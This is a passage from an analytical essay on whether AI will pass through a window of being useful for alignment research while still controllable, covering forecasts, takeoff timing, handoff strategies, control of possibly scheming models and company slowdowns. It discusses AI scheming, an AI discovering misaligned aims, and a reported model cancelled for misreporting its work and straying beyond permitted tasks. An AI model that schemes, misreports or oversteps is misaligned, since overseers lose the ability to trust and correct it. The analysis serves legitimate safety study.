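None of these experiments tested experts reading research in their own field. The participants were mostly students and online workers who spent a few minutes on a political issue or a trivia question. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticizes earlier work for focusing on public policy and on people in the US and UK. In most of the experiments, the AI was also told to argue for an assigned position, which a research assistant normally wouldn't be.

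Experts have better defences because they can take a week, inspect the data, rerun an experiment and ask a colleague. The researchers who rejected both AI-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study are an encouraging example, although they had already worked out their own answers to the questions.

Knowledge of a subject may protect people less than one would hope. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more of its questions correctly but were no harder to mislead. Only 3% of these self-ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to mislead. In the 2026 political experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

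Truth has an advantage among confident readers, and experts should benefit from it more. An interpretability researcher will probably notice a false statement about a standard method. But people want AI's help most with questions that no expert can answer confidently, and the advantage nearly disappeared when readers weren't confident. Confidence also isn't always a good guide. On the deliberately tricky questions in these experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

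In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a researcher describes asking AI models for new mathematical proofs. Claude 3.5 was the first whose proofs could fool the researcher for a while. Proofs from o1, an early reasoning model, looked more convincing, and their flaws took longer to find. Often a proof assumed what it was supposed to prove. This is one person's experience with old models, and mathematicians can now ask for a proof that a program like Lean will check. Safety arguments have no such checker, so the same pattern could last much longer there.

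A commenter objected that an AI that produces plausible nonsense is just weak, so its ideas for improving itself would fail too. The researcher replied that quick tests catch bad ideas whose effects show up immediately but miss bad ideas about long-term effects. An AI could therefore be good at making models more capable and still write convincing but wrong arguments that they are safe.

The need for feedback is probably the finding that carries over best to experts. People became more careful about a bad adviser mainly when they found out it had been wrong, and reviewers of safety research may not find out for years. A company could supply some of the missing feedback by planting errors in a sample of the AI research its staff review, then telling them which ones they missed. The company would also learn how often its experts accept true and false claims, and whether a new model is closer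 to explainer A or explainer B.

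## Forecasts and expert arguments: will development pass through the region?

Finding out how often reviewers accept an AI's mistakes takes time, and so does most other safety work that people hope to do while AI is useful but still manageable. Whether they will have that time depends on three claims, which are easy to confuse:

- The region exists. Developers could build an AI that speeds up alignment research substantially and isn't yet too dangerous.
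- Development will enter the region. At least one AI that a company actually builds will have such a profile.
- Development will stay there long enough to matter. People will get a lot of safety work done before someone builds an AI beyond the danger edge.

Each claim can be false even if the ones above it are true. Claude Opus 5's combination of strong research skills and weaker exploit-writing, for example, lasted only about two months.

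Much of the disagreement about AI risk may be about how quickly AI will transform the world after it reaches human level. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observes that even people who don't worry much about catastrophe now often expect human-level AI within ten years. Cotra suspects they differ from worried people mainly in expecting that transformation to take a long time.

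### A timing example

In a hypothetical example, usefulness depends only on research judgement and danger depends only on strategic reasoning, both measured from 0 to 1. Judgement starts at 0.4 and must reach 0.6 for the AI to be useful. Strategy starts at 0.2 and becomes dangerous at 0.5. The time between the two events is

window = (0.5 − 0.2) / (yearly growth in strategy) − (0.6 − 0.4) / (yearly growth in judgement)

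| Case | Judgement per year | Strategy per year | Useful after | Dangerous after | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2 years | 2 years | none |
| Judgement grows twice as fast | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| The same, but strategy also speeds up | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 year | 1.5 years | half a year |

The region exists in all three cases, since an AI with judgement of 0.7 and strategy of 0.3 would be in it. With no special effort, development never produces such an AI. Doubling the growth of judgement opens a one-year window, and spillover into strategy cuts that to six months. If strategy's growth also doubled, to 0.30 a year, the window would disappear.

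Slowing everything down equally, by halving both growth rates, doubles any existing window but can't create one. In the first case, it helps only if people use the extra time to improve safeguards. If they raised the danger threshold from 0.5 to 0.56, for instance, the AI would become useful after four years and dangerous after 4.8, leaving a window of nearly ten months.

Real development also moves in jumps. Suppose abilities grow at the rates in the last row, and a company finishes one model after nine months and the next a year later. The first model has judgement of 0.55, so it isn't useful enough, and the second has strategy of 0.55, so it is too dangerous, which means the company has skipped the window. A company that finishes a model once a year, with otherwise random timing, will miss a half-year window half the time, while one that finishes a model every three months can't miss it.

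A company that builds a model in the region can keep using it for as long as it likes. Development moves past the region only because that company or a rival builds a stronger model.

### Coding first, judgement later

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has tried to estimate real growth rates. In its model, AI first automates coding and then research taste, which is judgement about what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Once AI has both, it can speed up its own improvement. The project's forecasts use three milestones:

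- An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* used a similar sequence in 2025, starting with an AI that does the best human coder's job faster and is cheap enough to run as many copies.

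This order gives some support to the view that development will pass through the region. Between the first two milestones, AI could do nearly all the engineering for alignment experiments while still depending on people for some of the judgement. The time between the coding and taste milestones is therefore a rough guide to how long AI will be a powerful assistant before it can replace its supervisors.

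In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, based their preferred forecast of the Automated Coder on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

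log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which gives a date of about May 2028. (The full model also lets AI speed up its own development.)

The doubling time is uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 and, about seven months later, 4, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered a model that was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for other researchers' opinions. Keeping 3.5 months would bring the Automated Coder forward by about half a year. Extrapolations from revenue and from time horizons gave similar dates to the uplift method, which the forecasters found encouraging. But they chose the inputs for all three methods themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing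 views.

### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier, and since August the project has assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the biggest change in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in response to a METR report on Anthropic.

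| Update | Main forecasts |
|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | slightly earlier dates; Kokotajlo gives even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November | a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027; a Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028 |

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A speedup that large requires much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase when people work faster.

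In August the project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. By November, it judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the change comes from using a different measure, since the August figure averaged several kinds of progress.

The November forecasts depend heavily on one report about one company. METR wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up at both ends of that range, its own contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.5 times. The project's most detailed calculation uses the lower figure for May, so little may have changed since then.

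Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November less than a 4% chance. The forecasters kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, and in these the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Because the model had given the observation such a low probability, it may be wrong in some way that also affects its forecasts. The forecasters looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

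Other people who follow the evidence closely are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than this or if it fails when the crucial events come later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought even 20% was high enough to require a serious plan.

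### How long would the gap last?

In August, Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder by about mid-2028 and gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of that year. That put roughly half a year between automated coding and superhuman research taste. The November update moves the second milestone earlier and gives little reason to expect a longer gap.

Ryan Greenblatt's rough risk figures, from the discussion of capability tests, imply that a careless company would reach a 1% risk when AI made AI development about five times as fast. This threshold gives another way to estimate the time left. If AI made development 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November, and the excess over 1 keeps growing at the same rate, that excess doubles every 3.3 months. Development would then be three times as fast about five months after November, and five times as fast after about eight.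 This extrapolates from only two uncertain points, but it suggests that people may have months rather than years to use AI that is already useful.

The gap could be longer if some kinds of judgement are much harder to automate. A variant of ronbodkin's model in *AI Takeoff* (2026) divides research taste into two skills. One is picking small experiments whose results will hold at full scale. A company can check this fairly soon, so AI can practise it. The other is choosing a measurable goal that matches the purpose of the research, which is much harder to check.

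The variant measures both skills in standard deviations among human researchers. The first skill improves by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures model, but the second improves by only 0.5. This delays a Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029.

A simplified calculation helps explain the delay. In the AI Futures model's median case, AI matches a median researcher's taste in September 2026. The calculation assumes that the best researchers are 3 standard deviations better than the median and that progress stays at 1.7 times the 2025 pace.

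| Yearly improvement at the 2025 pace | Time to match the best researchers |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 7 months |
| 2.3 standard deviations (Lifland's estimate) | 9 months |
| 0.5 standard deviations (the variant's slow skill) | 3.5 years |

Nobody has measured the slow skill well enough to choose between these rows. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results in which Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but the tasks had checkable answers. The results are therefore good evidence about the skill AI can practise, but much weaker evidence about the slow skill.

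Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, also thinks it is plausible that AI will be vastly superhuman at mathematics and other formal subjects for several years while still being worse than people at most office jobs.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task that anyone can specify. People would still do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. Narayanan cites software as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write almost all of their code, but they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to notice problems and intervene. However, software companies may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, where METR has estimated that AI has a much larger effect on the pace of progress.

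The region doesn't necessarily stay open for longer if AI improves slowly at one skill. Hacking has improved along with coding, which AI can practise easily, so AI could become too dangerous to manage while its judgement about goals is still poor. That poor judgement would delay a handoff, but AI would already be too dangerous for many of the years before it.

### Smart enough to help but too weak to rebel?

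Some sceptics think the region is too small to matter or doesn't exist. In 2025 they made a four-step argument against the hope that AI could solve alignment while remaining too weak to rebel.

1. To take over alignment research, AI would have to surpass top experts at AI research, philosophy and most other digital research. Many fast copies of such an AI might be able to take over the world with those abilities alone.
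2. Human instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities everywhere, and the AI can't ask about each one. It therefore has to be good at working out what a set of competing aims adds up to.
3. The AI would spend the equivalent of years studying the motives of AI systems. If its own aims differed from its developers' aims, it would almost certainly find out, and then wonder why it should help them.
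4. Even if some level of ability avoided this problem, it would be a small target. Current training methods are too crude to hit it safely, and companies competing for more capable AI would go straight past it.

Greenblatt agrees that an AI people rely on for all their safety work could take over almost by definition, because they have stopped checking it. Greenblatt also doesn't expect the AI to stay unaware of its own motives.

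The hope is that people can get a lot of useful work out of AI while they still control it, even if it is misaligned and knows that it is. They would use that work to align the later AI that takes over the research. That later AI would need to be only slightly better than top human experts, which should make it much easier to align than a vastly superhuman one. It would need to avoid scheming and make a real effort on open-ended tasks that nobody can check, but it wouldn't need perfect values.

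The sceptics think that making AI somewhat better aligned adds almost no safety until the alignment problem is nearly solved. They argue that nobody knows how to give specific goals to any AI, weak or strong, and that a method that worked reliably on a weak AI would require such deep understanding that it would mostly work on a strong one too. Greenblatt thinks that AI around the level of top experts might not scheme at all, with dedicated effort or perhaps even without it.

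Experts also disagree about what kind of work alignment needs. It might consist of many small contributions that each help, and AI can supply millions of them. But it might also include a few problems that need breakthroughs of genius. In that case AI could do years of useful-looking work without reaching the usefulness edge, because reaching it would require AI that can make those breakthroughs.

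#### The ability that lags behind

A handoff requires several abilities, and Greenblatt's hope depends on all of them becoming good enough before AI is wildly superhuman in general. Suppose a handoff needs conceptual judgement of 0.6. If AI reaches that level when its other abilities are at 0.7, the condition holds. If its other abilities are at 0.95 by then, people will have had to live with an extremely dangerous AI while waiting for its judgement to improve.

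Greenblatt thinks the condition probably holds, at least if people work on the abilities that lag. This qualification matters because recent evidence points to larger gaps than Greenblatt expected. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI can complete software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's usual tasks when the results are easy and cheap to check. Greenblatt had predicted a factor of about 4, and the true factor might be well over 100. The ordinary tasks AI can complete inside AI companies are only a half to a third as long as those it can complete on METR's. The gap between easily checked work and ordinary work is therefore roughly 40- to 60-fold.

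These are all software tasks, and conceptual research is even harder to check. But AI can be ahead in easily checked programming without being superhuman in general, so the condition could still hold. It would fail if the leading abilities were enough to cause a catastrophe, and hacking is the ability most likely to be enough.

The sceptics' argument is strong against a full handoff to AI that people can still stop, but Greenblatt doesn't propose that. It is weaker against supervised assistance, because agents in 2026 found training methods that reduced deception and other measured failures. A sceptic could reply that such failures aren't the hard part of alignment.

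### Handing off near the minimum

If people hand over safety research to AI, they have to choose how capable that AI should be. Part of the case for stopping just above the minimum needed is that weaker AI is less likely to scheme, is easier to check, and does less damage if someone steals it or uses it to seize power. Redwood Research adds that companies will be tempted to go further, because a handoff sounds more frightening than training another model. They may keep postponing the handoff while they build AI that is more dangerous to hand over to.

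A stronger AI's extra speed may matter little. Suppose people need three months to prepare the handoff, and the AI then has to do work that would take people 20 months. At 20 times human speed, the AI's part takes one month, for a total of four. At 500 times human speed, it takes little more than a day, for a total of just over three months. Making the AI 25 times faster shortens the total by only about a quarter, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

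The AI must also keep its successors aligned as they improve. Redwood Research thinks the extra effort this takes might be negligible or ten times the effort spent on improving capabilities. It gives a good enough first AI a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over rivals, but marks this figure with a question mark.

This plan works only if the minimum capability needed for a handoff is below the level at which AI becomes too dangerous to manage. If a handoff does require AI to learn as efficiently as a top human expert, the minimum could be far above that level.

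Redwood Research sees two ways around the problem. AI might make up for slower learning with more data and other advantages. Efficient learning might also take so much computing power that an AI could use it only for a few crucial questions. But the extra data would help least on questions where little data exists, which include some of the most important safety questions.

### The 2026 argument for an early handoff

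In 2026, supporters went further and argued for handing over early, even though people couldn't stop a scheming AI afterwards. They assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. If a reckless rival is three months from an AI that rapidly improves itself, and dealing with this safely takes 25 to 125 years of conceptual progress at the human pace, the company would need to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people do.

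If people check everything, AI might speed up conceptual work tenfold, which gives only two and a half years of progress in three months. Without detailed checks, AI might think 50 times as fast as people. Using 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 researchers might multiply the speedup by 10 to 20, and working around the clock might multiply it by another 3. The total speedup would then be 1,500 to 3,000 times, which is more than enough.

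Because nothing would stop a scheming AI after the handoff, the company should choose a weaker model that is less likely to scheme. It should also avoid waiting so long that its current AI can no longer finish the work in time. The company would then have to train a stronger AI, which would use up more of its lead and leave it needing an even stronger one.

The conclusion depends on numbers that are guesses. If the problem needed only two years of progress, supervised AI would be enough. The argument also compares risks that nobody can measure well. In a hypothetical example, a company can make an early handoff to a model that has a 10% chance of scheming, with nothing to stop it if it schemes. Or it can use a stronger model that has a 20% chance of scheming, with supervision close enough to stop a scheming AI three times out of four. The second option lowers the risk from 10% to 5%, but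 close supervision slows the work, so the company may fail to deal with its rival.

| Risk from the rival if the company keeps supervising | Total risk with supervision | Total risk with an early handoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 3% | 7.9% | 10% |

An early handoff is therefore better only if outside dangers are large and people can't reduce them in other ways. The rival might have setbacks, governments might step in, or the companies might agree to slow down. Handing over to a scheming AI in the first month would give up these chances.

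The argument also assumes that the company adjusts its plans to the AI's abilities. Supporters want to improve AI's conceptual reasoning so that a weaker model can take over alignment research. If the company trains models until a fixed date instead, better reasoning could make the final model more dangerous without making it any smaller. If the company never hands the research over to AI, human reviewers will still limit the work, and the extra reasoning ability will mostly add risk.

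Better reasoning could create another risk if the sceptics are right about how AI discovers its motives. A misaligned AI might be harmless for a while because it isn't reflective enough to notice that its aims conflict with its developers', and teaching it philosophy could make it notice the conflict.

### Will companies slow down?

All of these plans depend on companies stopping or slowing down at the right moment, even though they earn money by releasing better models. OpenAI, for example, accepted the cost of lost revenue when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. It had planned to release the model in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Observers expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar's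 *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026).

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. A research assistant must do both, so the model may have become better at long tasks but less suitable for safety work.

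The case shows that a leading company will give up a valuable release over bad test results, but it is much weaker evidence that a company would stop at the danger edge, which depends on an AI's abilities, not its behavior. A well-behaved model with the same abilities might have passed the tests. By December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network even more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra had. Cancelling a release doesn't make the next model less capable. For everyone outside the company, the cancellation made the step between released models larger, and larger steps are more likely to skip a short window.

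Anthropic has tried to slow AI development. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

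Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". If Anthropic is progressing at twice its historical rate, six weeks of progress now equals about three months at the old rate. The delay would also lengthen the half-year window in the timing example by a quarter, provided no rival used the time to catch up. But a company that delays pretraining could still improve its existing models with reinforcement learning.

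Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days.

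The rule is more interesting for how it separates uses of the new model than for the delay. It still lets Anthropic use the model for safety research during those two weeks, which gives that work a short head start. AI agents can get something done in that time, since those in Anthropic's study of alignment failures needed at most 48 hours per problem. But two weeks is far too short for people to check a large body of conceptual work.

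Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters. A company that waits alone risks losing its lead, but a law would hold back its American rivals too. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors didn't treat a small slowdown as a disaster, though they might react differently to a long one.

Lifland and colleagues want much more than this, calling for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies aren't on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, but still thinks regulating fully autonomous self-improvement would be better than limiting computing power. Such a rule would let AI keep helping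 with research as long as people remained part of the process.
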